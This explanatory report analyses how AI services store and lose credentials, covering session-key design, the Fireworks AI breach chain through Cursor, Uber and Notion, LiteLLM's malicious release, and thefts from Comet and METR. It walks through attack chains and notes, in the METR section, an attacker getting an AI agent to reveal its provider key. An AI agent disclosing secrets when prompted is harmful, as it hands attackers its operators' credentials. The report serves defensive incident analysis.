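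It is unclear how much a stolen master key would expose, because HashiCorp's account is inconsistent about the number of keys. Most of it describes a single master key for all customers, but the conclusion mentions more than 20 keys, one per organisation. A thief with the database and a single master key could read every organisation's data. Separate keys would limit the theft of one key to one organisation's data, although an attacker who took over Vault would still get every key.

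### What deleting a session key achieves

HashiCorp says session-level keys give Ari forward secrecy. When a session ends, the application removes the session's data key from memory. Anyone who wants to read the conversation afterwards must ask Vault to unwrap the stored copy of that key and must supply the exact session ID. These IDs are unique, so HashiCorp concludes that old sessions become inaccessible.

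Removing the data key from memory deletes only one copy, and Vault can restore it as long as the master key, the wrapped data key and the session ID all exist. An attacker doesn't need to guess the session ID if it also appears in a database row, a trace or a backup, so it doesn't help that a random ID of this kind typically has 122 random bits. HashiCorp also says that the audit log records every cryptographic operation with details of its context. If those details include the session ID in readable form, the log preserves the ID that is supposed to disappear.

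To make an ended session unreadable, Ariso would have to erase the unwrapped data key from every server's memory and also destroy every copy of at least one of these:

- **The wrapped data key.** This is the most practical choice if the key belongs to that session alone, but the deletion has to reach the backups too.
- **The session ID.** Ariso would have to find it in every log, trace and database that recorded it.
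- **The master key.** Destroying it also makes everything else that depends on it unreadable.

Any unencrypted copy of the text, in a log for instance, would survive all three.

An attacker who copied the database before the deletion already has the wrapped key, and probably the session ID. In that case only destroying the master key helps. Forward secrecy in TLS covers this situation, so a storage system described as forward secret should cover it too.

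A provider can get part of this benefit by creating a new master key each day and destroying it when that day's conversations expire. Take the service from the first section, with a million sessions a day and 30 days of storage. Suppose a thief copies its encrypted store for a year and then steals every master key that still exists. The thief can read about 30 million conversations if the service uses daily keys, but all 365 million if it uses one permanent master key.

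Ordinary rotation does not have this effect. HashiCorp says that rotating the master key automatically updates all the derived keys, but Ariso has to keep the old version until it has rewrapped the data keys that were wrapped under it.

### What a shared secret saves

Sharing a secret among many records saves computation. *Benchmarking Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation in S3-Compatible Object Storage under Client Concurrency* (Lingala, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) measured the saving with ML-KEM-768, the post-quantum algorithm from the previous section, in the kind of store cloud providers use for files and backups. Public-key encryption is useful there when a program, such as one that ships logs, has to write records that it must not be able to read. The program encrypts with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt the result.

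In the standard setup, every stored object had its own secret. In the alternative, the client created one secret, called a session root, and derived a separate data key from it for each object in a batch. A "session" in this paper is a batch of objects, not a user's conversation. The team wrote one-kibibyte objects, with limits of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 objects per root. With a limit of ten or more, sharing a root reduced the client's processor time per request by 2.1 to 3.7%, and a limit of ten achieved nearly all of that reduction.

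Writes were not measurably faster because the storage server was the bottleneck. In a read test where the client was the bottleneck, throughput rose by 3.3%. That is the best case, since the client read the same 32 objects repeatedly and rarely needed a new root.

Anyone who steals a root can derive the data keys of all the objects it covers, so raising the limit from 10 objects per root to 1,000 makes the possible loss a hundred times larger and saves almost nothing more. Lingala and colleagues name process memory, crash dumps, swap files and logs as places where a root might leak. A time limit also helps. When each root expired after one second, it covered a median of 248 objects under heavy load and 94 under light load. The team recommends a separate secret for every object unless measurements show that the client's processor is the bottleneck, in which case it recommends the smallest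 batch that gives the saving.

The lasting overhead of ML-KEM is 1,056 bytes of extra storage per object compared with a conventional elliptic-curve exchange, or about 32 gigabytes for 30 million conversations.

The recipient's private key opens every object, whether or not the objects share roots. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a design for small firms in which this is also true. The firm's computer encrypts each file under a fresh AES-256 key before uploading it, and protects that key with the firm's ML-KEM-1024 public key. Someone who steals a file key can read only that file, but the firm's private key recovers every file key and so exposes all the files, whatever the cipher.

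Replacing the key pair protects only new files, because the firm must keep the old private key to read the old ones. Bin Junaid also states that giving each file its own key does not provide forward secrecy. Separate keys prevent a thief with one file's key from opening another file, but a thief with the private key can still open them all. HashiCorp's account of Ari conflates this isolation between files with forward secrecy.

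### Northflank: all variables presumed decrypted

Northflank hosts other companies' applications and databases, and its customers store passwords and access keys there as environment variables. At 11:43 UTC on 30 October 2026, the security firm Wiz alerted Northflank to a threat, according to Northflank's *Status Page* (2026). Engineers made a first change to the network rules at 12:02. At 13:40, the company told customers to replace their variables immediately, and at 13:58 it told them to assume that attackers had decrypted all of them. The warning covered secrets attached to single programs, secrets shared by groups of programs and global secrets. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

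Northflank then made it possible to rotate the secrets of six kinds of database and other add-ons, and turned on audit logs for all customers, including those on free plans, as Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports. By 1 November it had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they reached. It also had not named the AI providers whose keys they used, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026).

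Northflank's notices of 30 October do not describe how it organises its encryption keys. The word "decrypted" suggests that Northflank encrypted the stored variables and that the attackers may have reached either the keys or a component allowed to use them. One master key for all customers would explain such a broad warning, but a separate key for each tenant would explain it equally well if one service decrypted variables for any component that requested it. A hosting platform has to decrypt a customer's variables whenever it starts that customer's program, usually with nobody present to approve it, so some part of the system needs standing access to the keys.

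As a precaution, Northflank told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted everything, but it did not report that they had. A provider that can't yet tell which customers' secrets the attackers opened has to warn all of them, even if each has a separate key. Tenant keys therefore limit the clean-up only if the provider also has reliable records of who used them.

Railway, another hosting platform, could give a figure after its own breach ten days earlier. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. That figure alone doesn't prove separate keys protected the rest, because it may reflect how much the attacker collected in the 26 hours before engineers shut off all access. Trend Micro (2026) reports that an April 2026 breach at Vercel, a third platform, affected only teams whose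 access the attackers had directly compromised, and only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, including Northflank and Railway.

### What narrow keys cost

Key services charge for keys and for requests. Amazon charges $1 per key per month, up to $2 more once the customer rotates the key, and $0.03 per 10,000 ordinary requests, according to Bin Junaid's July 2026 price comparison. The example service would pay $2,000 a month for one master key for each of its 2,000 tenants. A master key for each of its 30 million stored sessions would cost $30 million a month. Wrapped and derived session keys avoid that charge, because the provider pays only for requests. Two requests per session, one to wrap the key and one to unwrap it later,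 would total 60 million a month and cost about $180.

Each request to the key service also takes time, and the application can't open anything while that service is down. Vault's median processing time for Ari was 0.46 milliseconds in a sample of 224 operations, excluding network time. Ari's cache supplied the key in 95.8% of cases, so the application rarely had to contact Vault. Amazon's storage service cuts requests to the key service by up to 99% by deriving the keys for individual objects from a temporary key for a whole storage area, as Lingala and colleagues note.

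Caching keys lets one theft expose more conversations, as in the NICE Actimize example. Suppose 20 application servers share the million daily sessions equally and keep each session's key in memory for an hour. Each server then holds the keys to about 2,000 conversations at any time. Keeping keys for five minutes would reduce that to about 170, but the servers would have to make more key requests when users return to a conversation after a pause.

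Search is harder to combine with session keys, because a database can't search encrypted text. If the law firm's administrator searched all 15,000 of its stored conversations for a client's name, the service would have to unwrap 15,000 data keys. Unwrapping them one after another at Vault's median speed takes about 7 seconds, plus network delays and the time to decrypt the text. Searching a single index for the whole tenant is much faster, but it recreates a tenant-wide secret alongside the session keys. The index contains many of the words in the conversations, or numerical summaries of their meaning, so anyone who gets the index and its key learns a great deal about all 15,000.

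Backups complicate deletion. If the wrapped keys are in the same database as the conversations, every backup contains both, and a deleted session stays recoverable until the last of those backups expires. If the provider keeps the wrapped keys elsewhere, it can delete them sooner, but after a failure it has to restore matching versions of both stores, because it can't decrypt the conversations without their keys.

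Losing a key makes the data it protects unreadable, just as destroying the key would. In Bin Junaid's design, the firm's private key is protected by a passphrase that no computer stores. The firm can safely back up the encrypted private key, but if everyone forgets the passphrase, all the files are lost for good. A provider with 2,000 tenant keys needs a way to recover each one, and every recovery copy is another key that an attacker could steal. Keeping all the copies in one safe would bring back the shared-vault problem from the first section.

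### When customers hold the key

A provider that stores both the data and the keys can read the data, and so can anyone who breaks into the provider or legally compels it. Bin Junaid proposes that the firm run its own key service on a rented server that costs €4.49 a month. The cloud provider then stores only encrypted files, which works because it never has to read them.

An AI provider has to decrypt a conversation to run the model on it. If a law firm keeps its tenant key in its own key service, the provider sends the wrapped data key there when an employee reopens a conversation. The firm's service unwraps the data key and returns it. The provider then decrypts the text and passes it through the gateway to a GPU worker, where the model processes it unencrypted. This leaves intermediate results in the KV cache and perhaps a copy of the text in a log. An attacker on that worker can read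 the conversation no matter who holds the tenant key.

Customer-held keys protect conversations that aren't in use. A thief who takes the provider's database and all the provider's keys still can't open a customer's stored conversations. The customer can refuse all requests to decrypt them as soon as it hears of a breach, and it can check its own log to see which conversations the provider asked to open. Northflank's customers had no such record for their variables, so they had to assume that all of them had been exposed.

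An attacker who controls the provider's application can also send requests to the firm's key service, and these may look just like real ones. A rate limit gives someone time to notice. If the firm's service unwraps at most 200 keys an hour, opening all 15,000 conversations takes 75 hours. The firm can then refuse further requests, but it can't take back text that the attacker has already copied.

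The firm also takes over the provider's job of keeping the key available and secure. If its key service fails, employees lose access to their past conversations, and if it loses the key, they lose them permanently. Bin Junaid's design assumes that attackers do not control the firm's server, which holds the private key in memory while a user is logged in. An attacker who takes over that server during a session can get the key to every file. A small firm without security staff may guard its server less well than a large provider would.

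## The Fireworks AI breach: how one vendor's keys opened other companies' systems

A company that hires an AI vendor often has to give the vendor a credential for some of its own systems, for example to read data for training a model. The security of the company's data then depends partly on how well the vendor guards that credential. In October 2026, attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. Three customers later traced thefts of their own data to Fireworks: Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant; Uber, the ride-hailing company; and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents.

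### Two break-ins in one month

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials, according to company bulletins summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had read environment variables used in evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Customers had stored API keys and access tokens in those variables. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data, or to the traffic passing through its models.

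The second break-in began with a security incident on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an attacker used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks notified customers on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

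By then Fireworks had hired investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and its first assurance was no longer true. The attackers had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on its main products for running and training models. Published summaries disagree about which break-in exposed the datasets. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes the exposure to the second break-in, while David mentions the datasets before discussing that break-in.

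Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. As of mid-November, the company had not disclosed how the attackers got its internal credentials.

### From a storage key to a tampered extension

The most detailed account from any customer is Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only access key to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, that it used to share data with the vendor. The bucket contained coding-agent traces, or records of sessions with Cursor's AI assistant. Most dated from 2025, and all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's code out of model training.

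An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. A few traces contained unredacted credentials. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online business tools Cursor uses. The tools held archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, summaries of some conversations with the coding agent, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

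The data stolen from Cursor's internal systems included another credential, which gave access to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The cache stores copies of extensions, which are add-on programs for the editor, so that users can download them quickly. On 29 October, the attacker put malicious copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the cache. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the marketplace offered the tampered extension from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it.

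The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up lasting access. On most computers the attacker couldn't log in, because that step needed administrator rights. But the extension left behind programs that kept running after the user uninstalled it. Cursor advised affected users to replace the credentials on their machines. The October notice named one tampered version, and the November account lists a second, so users who had only checked their version number against the October notice might have wrongly thought they were safe.

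Each step depended on a permission that somebody had granted for an ordinary reason.

| What the attacker had | Permission that allowed the next step | Control that could have ended the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The key issued to Fireworks | Read the shared bucket | Accept the key only from Fireworks' network |
| The traces | Use the credentials inside, which still worked | Redact the traces and revoke any credentials found in them |
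| Credentials from the traces | Enter Cursor's business tools | Require a company device or network as well |
| Data from Cursor's internal systems | Use a further credential, which also still worked | Keep credentials out of that data, or let them expire quickly |
| The credential for the cache | Add files to the marketplace cache | Compare every cached file with the original before serving it |

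Cursor only partly explains two of these links. It doesn't say why traces of coding sessions contained credentials that opened its own business tools. Its employees probably use Cursor too, so their sessions may have been among the traces. It also doesn't say where the attacker found the credential for the cache. Cursor has since added scanning for secrets across all its code repositories, which would fit a credential left in archived code but doesn't prove it.

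The control in the last row depends least on these unknowns. Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that never contained the malware. If Cursor had compared a digest of each cached file with a digest of the registry's copy, it would have found the difference no matter how the attacker got in. The digests would have to come from somewhere the cache credential couldn't change, or the attacker could replace both the file and its digest. The check would take a little computing time and make the marketplace depend on a second system.

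### Why a read-only key reached so far

The key that Cursor gave Fireworks was narrow by the usual standards. It was issued to one vendor and could read, but not change, the data in one bucket. A reviewer who looked only at those permissions would have found little to object to.

Read-only access stops a thief from changing data, and here it meant that the attacker couldn't use this key to plant false traces in material for model training. It does nothing against copying. The formula in the first section, which counts the sessions a secret opens, therefore needs another term when the data itself contains secrets:

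reach of a key = the data it opens + the reach of every working credential in that data.

"Reach" appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation has to continue from one credential to the next until the data contains no more credentials. Stopping after the first term will underestimate the damage.

According to Cursor, the stolen traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users not in Privacy Mode, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. Cursor doesn't give the underlying numbers, but out of a million people these limits would be 500 and 100. The tampered extension could have reached as many as 5,000 users, most of whom may never have had a trace in the bucket. The attacker also read support emails from another group of people, but Cursor doesn't say how many.

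Coding-agent traces are especially likely to contain credentials. An agent opens configuration files and runs commands, and the session record can include the files' contents and the commands' output. Users also paste keys into the conversation when a login fails. A company that treats traces as training data may protect them less carefully than it protects its password store, even though both contain some of the same secrets.

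### What the attacker did not reach

Cursor lists a good deal that stayed out of reach:

- prompts and code from users in Privacy Mode, customers' code repositories, and live requests to AI models
- the production systems that run Cursor, and its other products
- the Cursor app, its official updates and the keys that sign its releases
- every other extension in the marketplace, and the plugins in a separate Cursor Marketplace

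The app probably mattered most. The attacker never accessed the code-hosting system that Cursor ships it from, which is separate from the one with the archived repositories. If the archived and current code had been in one system under one set of logins, the same credentials might have let the attacker add malicious code to the next release.

Release-signing keys protect a later stage. A software company signs each update with a private key so that users' computers can reject files from anyone else. An attacker with that key could have made malware look like a genuine update, much as Storm-0558 used Microsoft's signing key to make valid login tokens. This would have put everyone who installs Cursor's updates at risk, instead of only the users who requested certain versions of one extension during 11 hours. The attacker would also have needed to get the false update onto users' machines, but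 the cache incident shows that this is sometimes possible.

Cursor had not put Privacy Mode users' sessions in the bucket, so no key to the bucket could expose them. Live requests were safe from this theft because the bucket held only old sessions for offline analysis. Both separations have drawbacks, since Cursor can't train models on data it leaves out, and it has to run and secure a second store for the data it copies.

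Cursor compiled the list itself, although outside forensic experts supported the investigation. The list doesn't show which of these boundaries the attacker tested. Some systems may have escaped because a boundary stopped the attacker, and others because Cursor revoked credentials before the attacker tried them. The last activity Cursor saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked. Cursor still redeployed all its production systems as a precaution.

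### What Uber and Notion had shared

Uber and Notion lost data in fewer steps. Neither has reported a chain like Cursor's, in which one stolen credential led to another inside the company.

Uber had built a cloud environment for the vendor that contained drivers' personal and licence details, including names and dates of birth, which Uber can't replace as it could a stolen API key. David reports, from Uber's notice to the Iowa attorney general, that someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read the data on 7 October. Uber's alerts didn't fire. Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the data connections. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* describes the route a little differently, as access to Uber's account with the provider. The difference affects which company controlled the last login check. Notices in three states list about 7,870 people,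 and Uber has not published a total. It has found no misuse so far and offers the drivers free credit monitoring.

Notion sent Fireworks the text itself, using the vendor to run open models in its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on the evening of 2 November that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only Notion's synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included real chat transcripts from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

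| | Cursor | Uber | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Fireworks had | A key to a bucket of coding-agent traces | Credentials for an environment with driver data | Chats to classify and requests for open models |
| What the attacker took | Traces, then data from Cursor's business tools | Personal and licence details | Chat transcripts |
| How the company cut access | Deactivated the key and moved model traffic elsewhere | Severed data connections on 9 October | Disconnected by 3 November and deleted its data on 4 November |

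Notion's quick deletion was sensible, and it came before anyone had told the company that customer data was at risk. But the attackers already had the transcripts, so deleting them only limited what a later intruder could take.

For most of the affected workspaces, the stolen transcripts had no author or workspace labels and left out the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a document the assistant had looked up. These omissions protect privacy somewhat, although a chat can still name a client or quote a contract. They protect credentials much less, because a thief can often use an API key without knowing whose it is. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later disclosed exposed third-party API keys. Notion had already told customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its assistant.

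All three companies point to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three thefts. Uber's date fits the break-in that Fireworks found on 6 October. Notion first heard from Fireworks after the second break-in, but that doesn't establish when the attackers took Notion's transcripts. Cursor doesn't say when the attacker copied its bucket. The cases could involve one group, or several that used the same stolen credentials.

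### Redaction and short retention

Redaction would have had to happen before the theft. Scanning software looks for text that resembles a password or API key and removes it before anyone shares the data. Keys with a fixed format are fairly easy to recognise, but a password in an ordinary sentence is much harder. A scanner that removes everything suspicious will also damage harmless code that the company wants for training.

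Even an accurate scanner leaves a substantial risk in a large store. Suppose a bucket contains 100 working credentials and the scanner has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It misses one credential on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Suppose the company also deletes the oldest 90% of its traces, and the credentials are spread evenly over time.

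| Control | Credentials left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Deleting the oldest 90% of traces | 10 | 100% |
| Redaction | 1 | 63% |
| Both | 0.1 | 9.6% |

The two controls work much better together than either does alone. Real scanners probably do worse than this example because their mistakes aren't independent. A scanner that doesn't recognize a company's key format will miss all of that company's keys. The figures also don't measure how much access a remaining credential gives. Most would open a small account, but one of the credentials in Cursor's traces evidently opened far more.

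Unlike deletion, scanning also lets a company tell a credential's owner to revoke it, which makes any copies in backups or a vendor's systems useless. After the theft, Cursor sent affected customers lists of keys to replace and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them, which it could have done before sharing the traces.

A 90-day retention limit would have deleted most of the traces in the bucket, because those from 2025 were at least nine months old by October 2026. That might have kept the attackers out of Cursor's business tools, unless the credentials they used came from one of the few newer traces. If the credentials came from 2025, they had stayed valid for at least nine months, and automatic expiry after 90 days would have made them useless even if Cursor had kept the trace.

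Such a limit means losing old data that could be used for training and analysis. Cursor could have set one itself because it owned the bucket, while Notion depended on Fireworks to keep its promise. According to KIberblick, which quotes Notion's help page, Fireworks had agreed by contract to retain no data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had retained data from the services Notion used. In its update, Fireworks doesn't address this and says only that its main products retain no data by default. A customer can't easily check what a vendor has deleted, so it is safer not to send data the vendor doesn't need.

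### Network limits and fast revocation

A network limit makes a credential work only from approved addresses. If Cursor's bucket had accepted the key only from Fireworks' network, a thief could not have used it from elsewhere. The same limit could have protected the business tools and the marketplace cache, so it might have stopped the chain at three points. It is the only one of the four controls that would have helped even if every credential had leaked.

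A network address limit would have failed against an attacker inside the approved network. On 24 October, the attacker was running a program on Fireworks' development machines, and if those machines were among the approved addresses, the bucket would have accepted the request. Cursor doesn't say where the attacker used its key. Approving only the few machines that process the traces would reduce this risk. But a vendor's addresses change when it moves work between clouds, and each change can break the connection until someone updates the list. Cursor has since tightened network limits across its service providers "where possible", which suggests some of them can't support such limits.

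Revocation works from anywhere, but only once somebody knows about the theft. Read and McCarthy studied two companies' keys stolen in one of October's vendor breaches and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. One of the keys gave access to AI models, and heavy use of it began only four days later. Revoking it before then would have prevented nearly all the misuse.

A company has less time to respond when the stolen key opens stored data, because the thief needs to copy the data only once. At one gigabit per second, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours. After that, revoking the key protects only data added later, and the company must revoke any credentials in the copied data before the thief uses them. To do that, it must know what was in the bucket, so a record of past scans would save time here as well.

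Uber acted late mainly because it was notified late. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, someone read Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard about it on 9 October. If Fireworks had warned every customer whose credentials it held on the first day, and Uber had cut the connection within hours, Uber might have protected its drivers' data. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers were at risk. Warning all of them would have interrupted many services unnecessarily, but only briefly, and the customers could have issued new keys.

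Customers can also monitor a vendor's access themselves. Alarms for failed logins or unknown accounts won't detect a thief with valid credentials, but an alarm for unusual amounts of data might, if the vendor's normal use is steady enough for comparison. Cursor says its monitoring detected the intruder, but doesn't say how long that took.

Cursor shut down internal and product services well beyond what the evidence required, which disrupted some features. It also closed the whole extension marketplace after finding one tampered extension, then replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure. A company that knows which systems each credential opens can shut down less. To do that, Cursor would also have needed to know that the traces it shared contained credentials, which it had overlooked.

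## Gateways and assistants that hold many customers' credentials

Cursor lost data through one key it had given to one vendor. Other AI services hold credentials for hundreds of customers. A gateway needs model providers' keys to forward requests, and an assistant that reads a company's email needs a token for the mailbox. An attacker who breaks into such a service finds all these credentials in one place.

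### How substitute keys work

Suppose a company has 200 programs that use AI models. Without a gateway, each program has a copy of the key that the model provider issued. With a gateway, the programs never receive that key:

1. An administrator stores the real provider key in the gateway's database.
2. The gateway issues each program a substitute key and records its monthly budget and the models it may use.
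3. A program sends a prompt to the gateway with its substitute key.
4. The gateway checks the key, the model and the remaining budget, then forwards the prompt with the real key.
5. When the answer comes back, the gateway deducts the cost from the program's budget.

The substitute key is worthless at the provider, and a network limit on the gateway can make it useless outside the company too.

Suppose each of the 200 programs has an independent 1% chance of leaking its key each year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, with or without a gateway. But the gateway changes how much a leak can cost. In the table, the company's account with each provider has a monthly limit of $100,000, and each substitute key has a budget of $500.

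| What the thief gets | Most the thief can spend in a month |
|---|---|
| The real key, copied from one program | $100,000 |
| One program's substitute key | $500 |
| The gateway's key for one provider | $100,000 |
| The gateway's keys for four providers | $400,000 |

The gateway limits the damage from the common accident, but a break-in at the gateway can do more damage than any single leak did before. An attacker who controls the running gateway can also read the prompts and answers of all 200 programs.

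The $500 limit holds only if the gateway enforces it. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* describes three flaws in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, that together let any low-privilege user become an administrator, run code on the server and steal every AI key the gateway managed. LiteLLM fixed them before the security firm Obsidian published the details in June 2026, but installations without the update remained exposed.

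Keys can also leak through a gateway's logs. LiteLLM's incident reports describe a bug from March 2026 that could copy callers' API keys, unencrypted, into spending logs and traces. The reports also describe how routing everything through one program lets that program's faults interrupt service. In April, an unresponsive database could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds, long enough for monitoring software to shut it down and cut off every program that relied on it. In February, substitute keys limited to Anthropic's models couldn't use a new Anthropic model for about three hours because the gateway's list of models was out of date.

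### LiteLLM: a key exposed in May and a malicious release in October

LiteLLM translates requests into the formats of more than 100 language models. The security firm Wiz found it in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version through the project's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how this happened.

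On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained a login credential for the Agent Platform, an experimental internal tool whose AI agents proposed changes to code. The company calls this credential a master key, although it didn't decrypt anything. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key, so any copy of it still worked.

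An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. The Agent Platform held a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The platform only needed permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the GitHub organisation's owner and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of all of LiteLLM's repositories. Two-factor login didn't help, because GitHub issues this kind of token after login and doesn't require a second factor again, even for sensitive changes.

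The attacker then collected secrets from LiteLLM's build system, including tokens for two engineers who maintained the code. The attacker used other stolen tokens to get into several internal systems, and looked there mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM kept its release settings in a separate repository with strict approval rules, and for a time the attacker couldn't get a change approved there. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off, then made the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository.

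Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens for two engineers. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway. Restoring the device requirement is therefore only a partial remedy as long as a stolen token can remove it.

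The malicious version reached PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages, at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it at 12:06, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Versions packaged for Docker, another way of distributing software, stayed online until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the few people who had access to the Docker account. Limiting access to a few people made the account safer but slowed the clean-up.

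Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). If the download rate was steady, about three quarters came after the researcher's report. Probably far fewer organisations were affected, because automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the package.

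The malware stole credentials from the computers that installed it. It ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, so it could expose much more than the gateway's model keys. LiteLLM told users to replace every password and access key that an affected computer could reach. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

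Checking the release's signature would not have protected users, because LiteLLM's own release system had signed it. The company says its private release for enterprise customers was unaffected. Earlier public versions were safe too.

### Why the April database flaw needed a different defence

In April 2026, LiteLLM's users had learned of a separate problem, a database flaw called CVE-2026-42208. That flaw was in the gateway software itself, so an attacker had to find and attack vulnerable gateways one at a time. In October, users installed the malicious code on their own machines through an update.

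| | Database flaw | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed | A connection to a vulnerable gateway | Control of LiteLLM's release system |
| What was at risk | Data and keys in that gateway's database | Any credential within reach of the computer |
| What protected users | Updating quickly | Not installing the new version |

A gateway closed to the internet was harder to attack through the database flaw, but it could still install the malicious update. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected a company from the October attack, but it would also have given attackers an extra day to use the flaw after the April disclosure. One solution is to install urgent security fixes as soon as they have been checked as genuine and to delay all other updates.

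Companies can also restrict their systems to installing specific versions. This protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image during an earlier PyPI attack in March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. In October, the attacker's release also replaced the Docker images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so systems that automatically followed those labels could install the malware without anyone choosing the new version.

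### Comet lost 29 keys and METR lost one

Evaluation tools hold keys for much the same reason as gateways. Comet's testing platform, Opik, needs access to model providers so that one AI model can grade another's answers. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a break-in between 24 and 26 October. An intruder used an API key from an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in the AI provider settings let the intruder take 29 of Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

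Comet has not explained exactly how the flaw worked, but its fix requires users to enter a saved key again when they change a provider's web address. This suggests that someone could previously change the address and make Opik send the saved key to a server they chose, even though Opik hid the key on the screen.

An AI provider noticed the unusual activity and told Comet, which revoked the keys and removed the inactive account from every workspace. Based on its access logs, Comet says the intruder didn't reach customers' data or keys. The separation between workspaces apparently protected customers, although a single flaw could expose many of Comet's own keys.

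METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lost only one key, but an attacker used it to spend credits worth about $600,000. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A flaw silently disabled the machine's login page and left the machine open to the internet for several days. The attacker got an agent to reveal its provider key, set up lasting access to the machine and used the key for three weeks, spending about $29,000 a day. The model developer had given METR the credits for free.

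METR often runs large tests, so heavy use and error messages didn't stand out. It also wasn't paying for the credits, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. The number of stolen keys is a poor guide to the cost of a theft. The theft of METR's single key was expensive because the key allowed a great deal of spending and kept working for weeks. Comet has not said how much the thief spent with Comet's 29 stolen keys.

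The key worked only for public models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models and models without safeguards behind separate access controls, and this researcher had no access to them. This separation limited the theft to computing credits. In May, METR learned that it had accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in a database meant for less sensitive material, and that a flaw in a public website made the database reachable. It found no evidence that attackers had read the outputs, but separate storage didn't protect them because they were in the wrong database.

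### The market for stolen model access

Criminals steal model access to use or sell, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials. In 2026, Google's security business Mandiant investigated cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in individual cases, and that some organisations' totals reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

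Some groups specialise in getting into accounts, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that combine many stolen accounts and sell criminals access to them. When one victim revokes a key, a customer can keep working because the mixer can send the next request through another account.

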